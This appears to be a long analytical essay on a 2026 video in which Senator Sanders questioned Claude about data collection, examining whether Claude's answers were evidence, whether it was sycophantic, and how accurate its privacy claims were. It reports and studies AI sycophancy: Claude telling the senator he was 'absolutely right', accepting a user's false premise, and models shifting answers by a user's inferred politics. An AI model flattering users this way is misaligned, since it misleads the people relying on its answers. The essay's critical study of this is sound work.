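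RedState's claim that "the witness and the subject are the same thing" is weaker than the rest of its case. Being the subject wouldn't disqualify a witness, since people often testify about themselves, and a defendant's account of what he did can be the best evidence in a trial. The claim is also wrong about this conversation, because Claude talked mostly about companies that track people and sell what they learn, and Claude isn't one of those companies. RedState confused Claude with them, as did the people who heard the interview as a confession, but it drew the opposite conclusion.

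The article ends with a warning that officials who treat AI output as validation will "stop questioning it." Sanders didn't stop questioning Claude about the moratorium. He seems to have treated it as an authority only where it supported him, a mistake politicians often make with experts and can make without being in awe of machines.

### Gizmodo's reply

Gizmodo argued that Claude's answers mattered even if Claude is not a witness. It expected Congress to eventually call in Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and question him about how the company trains and runs its models. Members could then read Claude's words back to him, and he would have to say either that his company's product gives out bad information or that it had been "more forthcoming than he has been."

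This avoids most of the problems with the admission argument. Amodei knows how Anthropic handles data, and he would have much to lose by misleading Congress about it. Claude's answer would only be a reason to ask him.

Amodei could easily escape the trap, though. He could say that Claude was right about advertising companies and data brokers, and that Anthropic is neither. He could also say that Claude makes mistakes, as the company already warns its users. The second answer would be a bit awkward because Anthropic sells Claude to businesses as reliable.

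A company can't always disown what its chatbot says. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its website's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fare refunds, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that chatbot was describing the airline's own rules to a customer who lost money by relying on it, while Claude was giving a senator its view of unnamed companies. Amodei would find it much harder to deflect a question about Anthropic's own practices, such as its use of customers' conversations for training, and anyone could ask that question without Claude's help.

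In a letter dated 10 August, Sanders (2026) directly challenged Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He opened by saying that new stories appeared almost daily about their companies "losing control" of the technology, and cited a model that OpenAI had lost control of the month before and the use of AI to create new viruses. Other people can investigate these specific events, so an executive has far less room to reply that the senator must be thinking of some other company.

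## Whether Claude was simply agreeing with the senator

Techdirt's headline says that Claude "just agrees with you," which could mean several things. Sanders's questions may have left little room for another answer, or Claude may have guessed from his name what he wanted to hear. He may have made a good argument, or Claude may defer to whoever is talking to it. Critics of the video called nearly all of this sycophancy, but each explanation predicts something different about what Claude would have told somebody else.

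### What counts as sycophancy

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define factual sycophancy as endorsing a claim because the user appears to believe it, when the model would otherwise recognize the claim as false. Showing that this happened requires knowing what Claude would have said if Sanders had expressed no opinion. The video can't provide that comparison because Claude answered each question only once, and only to Sanders.

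They also argue that a change of answer should be judged by the evidence the model had at the time. A model does nothing wrong if it drops a correct answer because a normally reliable source contradicts it, but it is being sycophantic if it adopts a correct answer only because the user insisted. *BASIL* (2025) expresses this standard mathematically with Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability. A user's bare "I disagree" is weak evidence, so it justifies at most a small shift.

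Sycophancy is harder to identify on policy questions because they have no agreed correct answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) defines "perspective sycophancy" as excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint, and measures it by asking people how closely a model's explanations of political topics match their own views. This measure doesn't establish how much mirroring is excessive.

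A leading question can produce agreement without any of this. Claude might have answered "you really can't" to anyone who asked Sanders's question about trust. The fault, if there is one, is that Claude didn't question the premise.

Adapting to a named user is different again. When Claude told Sanders that his focus on privacy was "so important, Senator," it was plainly responding to who he was, though the claims about data that came before the compliment may have been the same for everyone. (The compliment also sits badly with Anthropic's own rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had added a guideline against unsolicited political opinions to Claude's standing instructions.)

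Researchers now try to measure these influences separately. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests loaded terms, slanted premises and information about the user as three distinct sources of political bias. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, not including Claude, on 450 political dilemmas, varying whether the prompt described the user's political type and whether it gave the user's opinion. Models that were easily swayed by an opinion were not necessarily swayed by an identity. When the prompt included both, the combined effect was generally smaller than the sum of the two, so even a strong reaction to Sanders's arguments would be weak evidence about the effect of his name.

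One Reddit user quoted by Aiello blamed models' tendency to agree with users on "reinforcement leaning [sic] for human preference." This is close to the standard explanation, that the people who rank a model's answers during training tend to favor agreeable ones. The same user thought companies make models agreeable so that customers keep paying, but the raters' preferences would be enough to cause the problem even if nobody intended it.

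### Asking as somebody else

In a post that Gizmodo embedded, Will Manidis wrote that Claude "admits" to Sanders that it collects data, but told "Trump" that the collection was "mostly harmless and Clearview is the issue." Clearview sells facial recognition to police.

If those answers were typical, Claude has a real problem, because someone who hears that a practice is "mostly harmless" and someone who hears a warning about it will come away with different beliefs. A doctor, by contrast, can explain a disease differently to a colleague and to a patient without misleading either.

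Manidis's post doesn't show that the answers in it were typical. Claude can give the same person different answers to the same question, and Manidis didn't state in the text of his post how many times he asked. He also didn't report an answer to an anonymous user, so readers can't tell whether Claude exaggerated for Sanders, played things down for Trump, or did both. Gizmodo still presented the pattern as a general rule.

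In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) compared how models answer users with different politics, though they used party labels instead of famous names. In April 2026 they put survey questions to six models, either with no introduction or after the user identified as a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. They measured how far the model's answers were from those of real Democratic-leaning respondents, on a scale where 0 means identical. On 500 questions that strongly divide the parties, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers moved 0.016 closer to the Democrats' for the progressive user and 0.115 further away for the conservative, a shift about seven times as large.

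If Manidis's comparison worked the same way, Claude gave Sanders roughly the answer it would have given a stranger, and its answer to Trump was the unusual one. Most critics assumed that Claude had changed its answers for Sanders.

However, Claude was already close to the Democratic answers, so it had less room to move in that direction. And on the 30 most partisan questions, the progressive label did reduce Claude's distance from the Democrats, from 0.258 to 0.173, while the conservative label increased it to 0.675.

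The larger problem is that the models don't treat an anonymous user as neutral either. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear, and when the user gave no introduction, they picked the Democratic-leaning answer 75% of the time. Claude's answers to a stranger may therefore already reflect a guess about the stranger's politics.

Readers of Schneier's blog raised the same issue in April. Chris Devers asked what Claude would have told someone equally prominent at the other end of the political spectrum. Clark Gaylord had tried something similar. He challenged the interview while impersonating William F. Buckley, the late conservative writer, and called the results "illuminating" but didn't post them.

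### Masnick's counter-interview

Mike Masnick's interview with Claude for Techdirt shows how much further Claude can go in agreeing with a user who first tells it what he is after. Claude obliged him by saying that the senator's question about trust had been "a leading question doing its job" and that it had given in to social pressure over the moratorium.

In Masnick's interview, Claude had a different user, an explicit briefing and new questions, mostly about the video instead of data collection. The interview shows that Claude can be led toward quite different emphases, but because almost everything changed at once, it can't show how much the briefing contributed. Masnick wouldn't dispute that, since he called the conversation "completely meaningless" as evidence about anything except Claude's readiness to agree.

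The clearest case of Claude accepting a user's mistake comes from Masnick's own interview, which was meant to expose that habit, though he seems to have missed the significance of the exchange. He told Claude that it had come round after Sanders told it that it was "being naive." Sanders never said that, but Claude accepted Masnick's version and built on it, comparing the exchange to someone saying "you're being naive, just agree with me." Claude could have recognized the claim as false if it had the transcript, and should have said that it couldn't check if it didn't.

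Claude also told Masnick that a question about how companies are "destroying your privacy" would get a very different answer from one about tradeoffs. This is plausible, but Claude's statement is weak evidence for it because Masnick had told Claude what he hoped to show. Anyone could test the claim by asking each question twenty times.

Masnick concluded that a chatbot is "a mirror, not a source." The video doesn't quite support this, because Claude didn't back the moratorium the first time Sanders asked.

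But Claude's first answer may be less independent than it seems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, released a month before the video, says that the public web data used in training ran up to May 2025. Sanders called for a moratorium in December 2025. If he was talking to Sonnet 4.6, Claude couldn't have learned his position from that data and could infer it only from his question. It agreed with him once he made his view clear.

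### The reversal

Masnick wrote that Claude reversed itself "because a human told it to," which leaves out Sanders's argument about lobbying. Aiello quoted a Reddit user who defended Sanders, saying that he had merely pushed back and that Claude's response "isn't his fault." This clears Sanders but leaves open whether Claude was right to change its mind.

A better defense is that Claude changed its answer in response to a relevant argument, which would be reasonable in some cases. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that good privacy rules would be worth 10 points if Congress passed them, and a moratorium 6. If each has a 40% chance of passing, the rules are the better thing to campaign for, because their expected value is 4 points and the moratorium's is 2.4. If lobbying cuts the rules' chance to 5%, their expected value falls to 0.5. The moratorium is then the better choice if its own chance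 is above about 8%, but not if lobbying has cut that to 5% as well.

Sanders's argument therefore justifies the switch only if a moratorium is noticeably easier to pass than privacy rules, and neither he nor Claude argued that it is. The leverage Claude mentioned is a reason to want a moratorium, but it doesn't make one more likely to pass.

It is harder to say how much weight Claude should have given Sanders's word. A senator knows better than most people what Congress will pass, so his forecast deserved some deference, but he was also campaigning for the moratorium. He introduced the lobbying claim with "as I'm sure you're aware," but the largest donations that reporters cited to support it dated from August 2025, after the training data described in the Sonnet 4.6 system card. Claude may have had no way to check his figure and could have said so. Instead, it told him that he was "absolutely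 right." A careful answer would have been that the argument favors a moratorium if the industry is spending what he says it is and if Congress can pass a moratorium when it can't pass the rules.

The best direct evidence comes from Cora7, where Mike Bailey and his AI assistant first sent Sanders's questions to Claude word for word, with no system prompt. Claude's answers closely resembled those in the video in substance. This suggests that Sanders's team wouldn't have needed to prompt Claude to speak in a certain way, though a commenter on Schneier's blog had thought it "obvious" that they did. The replay doesn't rule out the influence of Sanders's name, which was still in the conversation. Claude noted that it couldn't verify his identity.

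In a tighter experiment, they then gave Claude the actual transcript up to Sanders's objection and had it write only the next reply, three times with Sonnet 4 and three times with Opus 4. All six replies moved toward a moratorium. None used the word "naive", but they included phrases like "that changes the calculus." Cora7 concluded that the change of position was real but the dramatic framing was not.

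The first half of that conclusion is fairly well supported for those two models, because six out of six would be unlikely if the true rate were much below 60%. The second half is not well supported, because even if Claude called itself naive in one reply out of five, all six replies would lack the word about a quarter of the time. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were also older than the Claude models current in March 2026, and the voice version may have had instructions that affected its tone.

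All six replies came after the lobbying argument. Cora7 never tested a version in which Sanders simply said he disagreed, so the replies don't show whether the argument changed Claude's answer or whether any objection would have. If Masnick is right, an objection with no argument behind it would have worked just as well.

Other experiments suggest that this varies widely between models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the effects of pushback with no content and a user's wrong opinion on three small open models. The empty pushback changed 38.6% of answers from a Llama model, slightly more than a stated opinion did, but only 10.7% from a Mistral model and 0.8% from a Gemma model. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, authority worked better than social pressure at first, and social pressure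 worked better when repeated. If the result carries over to Claude, a senator objecting once is closer to the first case.

### How easily Claude models give way

The Reddit users' complaint that Sanders had used Sonnet instead of Opus implies that a stronger model would have kept its position. Cora7's small test does not support that, as Opus 4 changed its position to agree in all three of its trials. In its system card, Anthropic judged the safety profile of Sonnet 4.6 broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.6, though that assessment covers far more than sycophancy.

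The complaint looks better supported for later models. Shapira and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 multiple-choice questions, each with a suggestion that contradicted the model's own answer. Half the suggestions were right. When the suggestion came from the user, Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time and Opus 5 only 21%.

But Opus 5 was also much harder to correct. When a source described as trustworthy made the same kind of suggestion, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time and Opus 5 did so 27% of the time. A model like that might have resisted Sanders, but it might also have resisted a better argument. When the researchers told models to be less sycophantic, the models gave less weight to good sources too. In smaller open models, removing the internal connections that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to useful corrections.

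The researchers also tested whether models agree with users more when they expect the user to see the answer. They told some models that the user would see it and others that only a private grader would. The models followed the user's mistaken belief about equally often in both cases, which suggests that they give too much weight to what users tell them. The common view that chatbots agree with users to please them therefore seems too simple, at least on factual questions.

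Models give in more often as an argument goes on. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play a stubborn, mistaken user who made a new argument each turn, while another judged whether the model being tested had given up the correct position. In one example, the user insists that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. Across 100 such false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 5 had failed to hold the correct position in 42% of conversations by the fifth turn and 74% by the twenty-fifth. (In three conversations it never stated the correct position, and the judge was also Sonnet 5.) With questions that assumed a stereotype, the figures were 9% and 21%.

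Sanders objected once, so these conversations put much more pressure on Claude than his did. They were also about questions with a correct answer. The closest study of political disagreement, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), suggests the opposite. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.8. The scripted users revealed their politics over several turns, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer without offering any new argument.

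Claude took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users. It declined to take one in 97% of its answers to everyone else, including strongly liberal users who had made their views clear. It did adapt to users when the stakes were low. Its support for pineapple on pizza averaged 8.2 out of 10 with users who liked it and 4.5 with users who didn't.

This may give Masnick's critics some support, because it shows a Claude model repeatedly declining to tell people what they wanted to hear, even under pressure. But abortion is a much more obvious topic for a developer to train caution about than data center policy. Opus 4.8 was also newer than any model Sanders could have used.

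Anthropic's published measurements do little to settle whether Claude was simply agreeing with the senator. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with thousands of prompts across hundreds of political stances. Fortune reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5. According to system card figures cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the model treated opposing requests unevenly 3.3% of the time, compared with 15.3% for Sonnet 4, one of the two models in Cora7's experiment.

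Anthropic still included political even-handedness among its tests when it released Sonnet 5 in June 2026. The 2025 test measures whether Claude will argue as well for one side as for the other. It doesn't vary who is asking or include any pushback, so a model could score 94% and still give in whenever a senator objected.

### A test that would settle it

A tester could extend Cora7's second experiment with a few additions, again giving Claude the transcript up to Sanders's objection and having it write the next reply, but varying the user's name, the policy he pushes for and whether he gives a reason. The anonymous version would also require removing every "Senator" from Claude's earlier answers.

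Testing pressure in the other direction requires a second transcript in which Claude starts out favoring a moratorium, so that it has a position to reverse, and the user argues for targeted rules. The user might say that states competing for data centers will block any national halt, while a privacy bill already has votes in both parties. People who don't know the purpose of the test should first confirm that this argument is about as strong as the one about lobbying.

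The tester would collect 100 replies for each condition and have readers who don't know the condition mark whether Claude switched to the policy the user wanted. The tester would also need to count separately the replies in which Claude declines to choose, as in Timoneda's study. The percentages below are invented to show what results to expect under three different explanations.

| Named user | User pushes for | Reason given | Claude follows arguments | Claude gives way to anyone | Claude suits the name |
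|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moratorium | None | 8% | 85% | 10% |
| Sanders | Moratorium | None | 9% | 87% | 75% |
| None | Moratorium | Lobbying | 74% | 90% | 20% |
| Sanders | Moratorium | Lobbying | 76% | 92% | 85% |
| A conservative senator | Moratorium | Lobbying | 73% | 89% | 12% |
| None | Targeted rules | Equally strong | 72% | 88% | 20% |
| Sanders | Targeted rules | Equally strong | 74% | 90% | 15% |

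If Claude follows arguments, the name should make little difference, and an objection without a reason should rarely change its answer. If it gives way to anyone, the reason should make little difference. If it tailors its answers to the name, it should switch readily when "Sanders" wants a moratorium but resist when "Sanders" argues for something he would be unlikely to support. The last two patterns would both be sycophancy. With 100 replies per row, chance would seldom move a figure by more than about ten points, so 8% and 85% clearly differ, but the gap between 74% and 76% could be chance.

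Claude might also shift easily toward supporting a moratorium but rarely away from it, whoever was asking. That would suggest a political leaning of its own, which is a separate problem from agreeing with the senator. A careful tester would also add a condition in which the user gives an irrelevant reason, because a model could have learned to give way to anything that sounds like an argument.

Real results would probably mix these patterns. Going by Timoneda's findings, a bare objection would likely make a recent Opus model change its answer far less than 85% of the time. The effect on the Sonnet model that Sanders reportedly used is much harder to guess.

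## Whether Claude's claims about data collection were accurate

Claude may have told Sanders what he wanted to hear, but its claims could still be accurate. Users agree under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) that they shouldn't rely on Claude's answers without independently confirming them, and Sanders published no such check. Public evidence supports most of what Claude told him about tracking, if "companies" means data brokers and advertising businesses. The evidence is weaker for its claims about prices set for individuals and political persuasion, and little of what Claude said applies to Anthropic.

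### Tracking and consent

Claude said companies collect people's browsing history, location, purchases, searches and how long they pause on a page. Techdirt considered the interview worthless as evidence but agreed that the list described what data brokers, ad-tech companies (which run targeted advertising) and some social media companies do.

Official investigations have described similar practices. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, examined nine data brokers and found that one held 3,000 "data segments" on nearly every American consumer. In 2024 it barred another broker, X-Mode, from selling data that showed people's visits to sensitive places such as clinics. FTC staff studying pricing software reported in January 2025 that retailers could track a shopper's mouse movements, which is similar to Claude's claim about pausing.

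The word "companies" covers businesses that get their data in very different ways. A shop records what its customers buy, and a social network records what its users look at. A broker buys records from many sources and combines them, so Claude's remark about data from thousands of sources fits brokers best.

Claude was also mostly right that people agree to terms without reading them. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults said they frequently click "agree" without reading privacy policies, and 67% said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data. Claude's phrase "have no idea" exaggerates this somewhat. The point about unread terms applies to apps and websites, but not to data brokers, which don't show people any terms.

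### Prices and votes

Claude said that companies charge different people different prices for the same product, and that personal profiles help determine those prices. Aiello mentions reporting on price experiments at the grocery delivery company Instacart as a sign that such claims were already familiar. The Instacart case supports only the first claim. In late 2025 Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative had volunteers look up the same groceries at the same stores at the same time, and about three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price. Instacart replied that the tests were random and used no personal data, and it ended them that December.

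The FTC staff's 2025 study is better evidence for prices that depend on the shopper. The staff read documents from companies that supply pricing tools and concluded that retailers can use a person's location or browsing history to set individual prices. But they illustrated this with hypothetical shoppers and didn't measure how many retailers do it. Individual pricing is certainly possible, and some shops probably do it, but Claude described it as routine.

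Campaigns have tried the kind of political targeting that Claude described. Aiello cites Cambridge Analytica and the data of some 87 million Facebook users, which outside apps obtained without the users' permission. That case shows that a consultancy obtained personal data for political persuasion, but not that its messages changed many votes.

Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested the persuasion part of Claude's claim in an experiment with more than 8,000 participants, published in 2024. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write political messages, some tailored to the reader's personal details. The messages persuaded people, but the tailored ones worked no better overall than the generic ones. The researchers tailored messages to attributes such as age and party, not to the financial anxiety or isolation that Claude mentioned, so the result doesn't refute Claude's claim. It does suggest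 that AI could be a problem for elections even if campaigns had no personal data.

### Whether profit rules out trust

Claude's answer that people "really can't" trust companies that profit from personal data is a judgment, and whether it is right depends on what people are trusting the companies to do. An advertising company has good reason to keep thieves and competitors away from its data, because the data is valuable. It has much less reason to limit its own use of that data. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to settle FTC charges that it had deceived users about their control over their information. The complaint was about what Facebook itself allowed, not a break-in.

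Data brokers have a poor record even at protecting their data from theft. In 2024 hackers leaked a huge collection of names, addresses and Social Security numbers from National Public Data, a company that sold background checks.

Claude had good reason to distrust companies that profit from data, but "can't" was too strong. Such a company may still protect data if the law heavily penalizes carelessness. Claude's first answer on the moratorium, with its rules on consent and deletion, was therefore at odds with its unqualified answer on trust.

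### Masnick's objection to treating the companies as one

Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt that Sanders and Claude treated data brokers, social media companies and AI companies as if they all did the same thing. He thought this would lead to rules that solve none of the problems, because each type of business needs different rules.

If Congress banned the sale of personal data, most data brokers would go out of business. A social network could carry on, because it sells access to people rather than the data itself. An advertiser asks it to show an advertisement to new parents in Ohio and never learns their names. An AI company that trains on its customers' conversations would also be unaffected, because it sells neither the conversations nor access to its customers.

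A right to deletion also works differently for data brokers and AI companies. A broker can delete a person's record, but an AI company that deletes a stored conversation has no simple way to remove what a model has already learned from it. Anthropic warns in its privacy policy, archived by the website ConductAtlas, that people's rights over its training data are limited and the process for using them is complex.

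A reader called Arianity commented on Masnick's article that someone who wants a comprehensive privacy law can ban the practices "across the board" and has less need to distinguish between them. Arianity added that Techdirt doesn't usually insist on the distinction when it discusses such laws.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows that this can work. It gives people rights against nearly any organization that handles their personal data, whatever its business model. But under the general privacy law California passed in 2018, people who wanted brokers to delete their data had to find and contact each one. A second law, passed in 2023, required a system that lets people send a single deletion request to every registered broker. Arianity seems right that lawmakers can start with general rights, and Masnick seems right that some of those rights won't be much use until lawmakers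 add specific rules.

Masnick's objection is stronger against the moratorium than against a privacy law. The FTC found those 3,000 data segments in 2014, long before the current rush to build AI data centers. Brokers could go on selling such records even if construction of the centers stopped. A halt would protect people from brokers only indirectly, if it gave Congress the leverage to pass a privacy law.

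Masnick also wrote that the big AI companies are building increasingly detailed profiles of people from their chatbot conversations. He said that how they store those conversations and use them for training deserves scrutiny, and Sanders could have asked about these practices.

### What Anthropic does with conversations

The Anthropic privacy policy that applied on the day of the video took effect on 12 January 2026. ConductAtlas (2026) found it still in force on 11 March, and the next version didn't take effect until July. The January policy still let Anthropic train its models on users' conversations unless they opted out.

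The training setting applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not to business or government customers. Sanders hasn't disclosed which kind of account he used. If it was a consumer account with training switched on, Anthropic was allowed to train Claude on the interview.

Anthropic had introduced the arrangement the previous August. The company said in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would keep conversations for five years if users allowed training and for 30 days if they didn't.

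Anthropic described this as giving users a choice. But Field, in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, reported that existing users saw a large "Accept" button with the training switch below it, already set to "On". Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), a help page dated three days before the video, said the company uses chats if "you choose to allow us", while its privacy policy said it uses them "unless you opt out". Users who clicked "Accept" without reading therefore counted as having chosen to allow training, which makes Claude's complaint about unread terms a fairly good criticism of Anthropic.

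Even after a user opts out, Anthropic can still use conversations that its systems flag for safety review and those that users send in as feedback. It keeps feedback for up to five years, including the whole conversation in which a user gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to the help page, Anthropic doesn't use "incognito" chats to improve Claude, even when a user has allowed training.

Anthropic's policy mentions browsing history and searches, which were also on Claude's list. In context, these are records of how people use Anthropic's own services, so they don't show that the company tracks people across the web. According to the help page, though, training data can include what Anthropic collects through Claude for Chrome, which works inside a user's browser. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that it may train on personal data from third-party sources,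 including data about people who have never used Claude and so never saw a switch for opting out.

| Practice | 19 March 2026 | Latest terms found, September to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer conversations | Yes, unless the user opts out | Same |
| Use after opting out | Conversations flagged for safety or reported by the user | Same |
| Retention | Five years with training allowed, otherwise 30 days | No announced change |
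| Selling data or showing advertisements | No | No |
| Identity documents and face scans | Not in the privacy policy | Possible for age or identity checks |
| Customers using Claude for personalized campaign targeting | Prohibited | No specific ban |

Anthropic announced the identity checks in June. A spokesperson said they were for a small subset of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The policy that took effect in July also changed the wording on disclosure to the authorities, allowing Anthropic to share personal data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for purposes such as preventing serious harm to people or property. The January version already allowed disclosure to protect someone's safety or assist an investigation, so the change was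 fairly small. The September version, the latest that ConductAtlas captured, mainly altered the section on South Korea.

Business customers have gained more control over their data, but people with ordinary accounts got no equivalent. In September, Anthropic announced a system that checks for misuse while storing data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). In November, Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

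The most striking change concerns political targeting, which Claude raised with Sanders unprompted. At the time of the interview, Anthropic prohibited customers from using Claude for it. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) relaxed a broader ban on campaign content but kept the prohibition on voter and campaign targeting. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, quotes the old rule, which barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", and reports that Anthropic dropped it on 12 November.

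Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still prohibits false election information, fake endorsements and deceptive efforts to keep people from voting. It also prohibits products that use manipulative techniques to impair people's decisions, which might cover a message designed to exploit a voter's loneliness. But a campaign could now use Claude to send one voter a truthful message about jobs and another one about immigration without breaking a specific rule. Claude gave Sanders a similar example of a threat to democracy.

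### Nothing new, and not an agent

The Daily Dot and Aiello both objected that Claude hadn't said anything new. They were right, but by calling its claims known facts, they accepted that the claims were accurate. The Daily Dot's explanation, that language models can only repeat ideas already on the internet, is wrong as a general rule.

The objection is stronger against Sanders's word "shocking", since reporters who had covered Cambridge Analytica in 2018 had no reason to be shocked. But some of the two thirds of Americans who told Pew they understood little or nothing about the subject might well have been.

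Techdirt objected to Sanders's word "agent", writing that Claude is "a chatbot, not an agent." Anthropic's documents show that Claude was both, depending on how someone used it. The company's consumer terms had provided since October 2025 for "Actions" that Claude takes on a user's behalf, such as manipulating software, and its January privacy policy covered "agentic sessions".

A chatbot receives what its user types, but an agent with access to someone's email can also read what other people wrote to them, and may pass it to outside services. Neither Techdirt nor Gizmodo made much of what this difference means for privacy. Anthropic explained in its July policy that such services receive the data directly and handle it under their own rules. According to the March help page, Anthropic doesn't train on raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but it may do so if someone copies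 that content into a conversation.

### Sanders's claim about political spending

IBTimes UK supported Sanders's figure of "hundreds of millions of dollars" by citing the money announced for two political groups, Leading the Future and Meta's American Technology Excellence Project.

Both efforts had grown by the time of the interview. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state politics through several committees. The total was $190 million, so "hundreds of millions" was a slight exaggeration if Sanders meant only these two. The figures include money raised or promised but not yet spent.

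His description of the purpose was less precise. Leading the Future says it wants one set of national AI rules instead of different state laws, though critics expect those rules to be weak. Meta's money was for state races, so it could do little directly to stop Congress from passing the privacy rules Claude had suggested. Neither group formed mainly to fight privacy law, although limits on training data would affect the businesses behind both.

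The phrase "AI companies" was also too broad, because Anthropic was spending on the other side. In February 2026, it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. That was far less than its opponents had, but Claude could have mentioned the donation, if it knew about it, when it told Sanders he was "absolutely right".

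## How the public and commentators responded

People who reacted to the video argued about whether a senator should have put the questions to a chatbot, many of them through jokes. Few disputed what Claude had said about data brokers and advertisers.

### What the jokes assert

Taylor Lorenz, a left-wing technology journalist quoted by The Daily Dot, wrote that the video reminded her of an old tweet about "typing 'I'm evil' into a google doc and getting scared." Her comparison implied that Sanders supplied the frightening words and Claude only displayed them.

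Lorenz's joke goes too far. A document shows only what someone types into it, but Claude brought up pausing on a web page and campaigns that look for isolated voters, neither of which Sanders had mentioned. The joke describes the mood of the conversation, which Sanders did set, more accurately than the content.

The other widely shared joke put Sanders into a meme based on *I, Robot*, the 2004 film in which Will Smith plays a detective who distrusts robots. In the meme, Sanders tells Claude to "pretend to be a scary robot" and is then alarmed by the performance he asked for. He never asks Claude to pretend in the published exchanges, so the joke works only for someone who thinks a leading question amounts to the same request. The Daily Dot credits the image to the X account @venturetwins, which belongs to Justine Moore, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that helped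 fund the campaign against strict AI regulation.

One Techdirt reader called the technology "an especially fancy Magic 8-Ball", after the toy that gives a random answer each time someone shakes it. Another recalled a scene from the cartoon *The Venture Bros.* in which a man insists that some women told him they were vampires. His friend replies that they were prostitutes and would have said they were Charlie's Angels if he had wanted them to. The two comparisons conflict, because a Magic 8-Ball's answers don't depend on what the user wants to hear. Cora7's replay of the moratorium exchange, in which all six replies moved toward Sanders, fits the second comparison much better.

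Will Manidis, the AI company founder, aimed at Anthropic instead. He lamented that after "a trillion dollars spent on ai risk teams" nobody had hard-coded the model not to tell Sanders "that you do crime." This is funny only if Claude had something to confess, so it assumes the opposite of what Lorenz's joke does. (A language model has no line of code in which to write such a rule. Anthropic could have trained Claude to avoid the subject or told it to in the system prompt.)

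RedState's headline, "Old Man Yells at Claude", adapts "Old Man Yells at Cloud", a newspaper headline from *The Simpsons* that appears above a photograph of the family's grandfather shaking his fist at the sky. RedState's version portrays Sanders as old and his anger as futile, although he doesn't yell in the video. It doesn't address whether Claude is reliable.

Some people joked about the video without making much of a point. One X user posted a screenshot of it with the words "New meme format just dropped", and a Reddit user had trained Claude to talk in Sanders's accent.

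### Reddit, Privacy Guides and Vox Populi

The Reddit comments that Aiello collected in *Bernie Sanders Had a Long Conversation With AI. Reddit Didn’t Hold Back* were mostly about technique. A user of the ClaudeAI forum wrote that "using AI to confirm a decision you already made" was the worst way to use it. Sanders had endorsed a moratorium three months earlier, which supports this complaint. He did get a counterargument out of Claude and answered it, but someone who wanted to test the decision would then have asked Claude for the best case against that answer.

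Another user accused Sanders of "beating an AI into submission" to get the answer he wanted, and called this the standard game. Sanders objected only once, and politely, so the comment sounds more like a description of the user's own experience with chatbots than of the video. The user who defended his pushback said that they "generally disagree" with him, so at least one person on Reddit judged the quality of the interview separately from the merits of the policy.

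People who care about privacy for its own sake were more impressed. On the forum of Privacy Guides, a website that recommends privacy tools, someone shared the video in a post titled *Sen. Bernie Sanders has chilling conversation about privacy* and quoted a summary of it by The Tech Pencil. According to the summary, Claude "named the lobbying," but Sanders had brought it up first and Claude repeated it back to him. The summary therefore credits Claude with the senator's own argument.

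The person who posted the video hoped it would change the minds of people who embrace AI, "even 'private AI'", but suspected it wouldn't. "Private AI" usually means a model that runs on the user's own computer or a service that promises not to keep conversations. Claude had warned about companies that gather and combine data, which gives people little reason to give up a program that doesn't send their data to anyone.

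Many readers of Vox Populi were frightened. One was shaken because Claude's voice seemed to take a breath between thoughts. Others cited Frankenstein's monster, *Ex Machina* and the *Terminator* films as warnings, whereas the *I, Robot* meme had used science fiction for ridicule.

One commenter there said Anthropic had committed to "reimburse" them for five titles they had written. Though they had more reason than most to distrust the company, they were "encouraged" by Claude's change of mind on the moratorium, provided nobody had manipulated it. They urged legislators to act on what Claude and "my dear Bernie" had agreed on. Reddit users cited the same change of mind as their main evidence that Claude's opinion was worthless.

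### Gebru's objection

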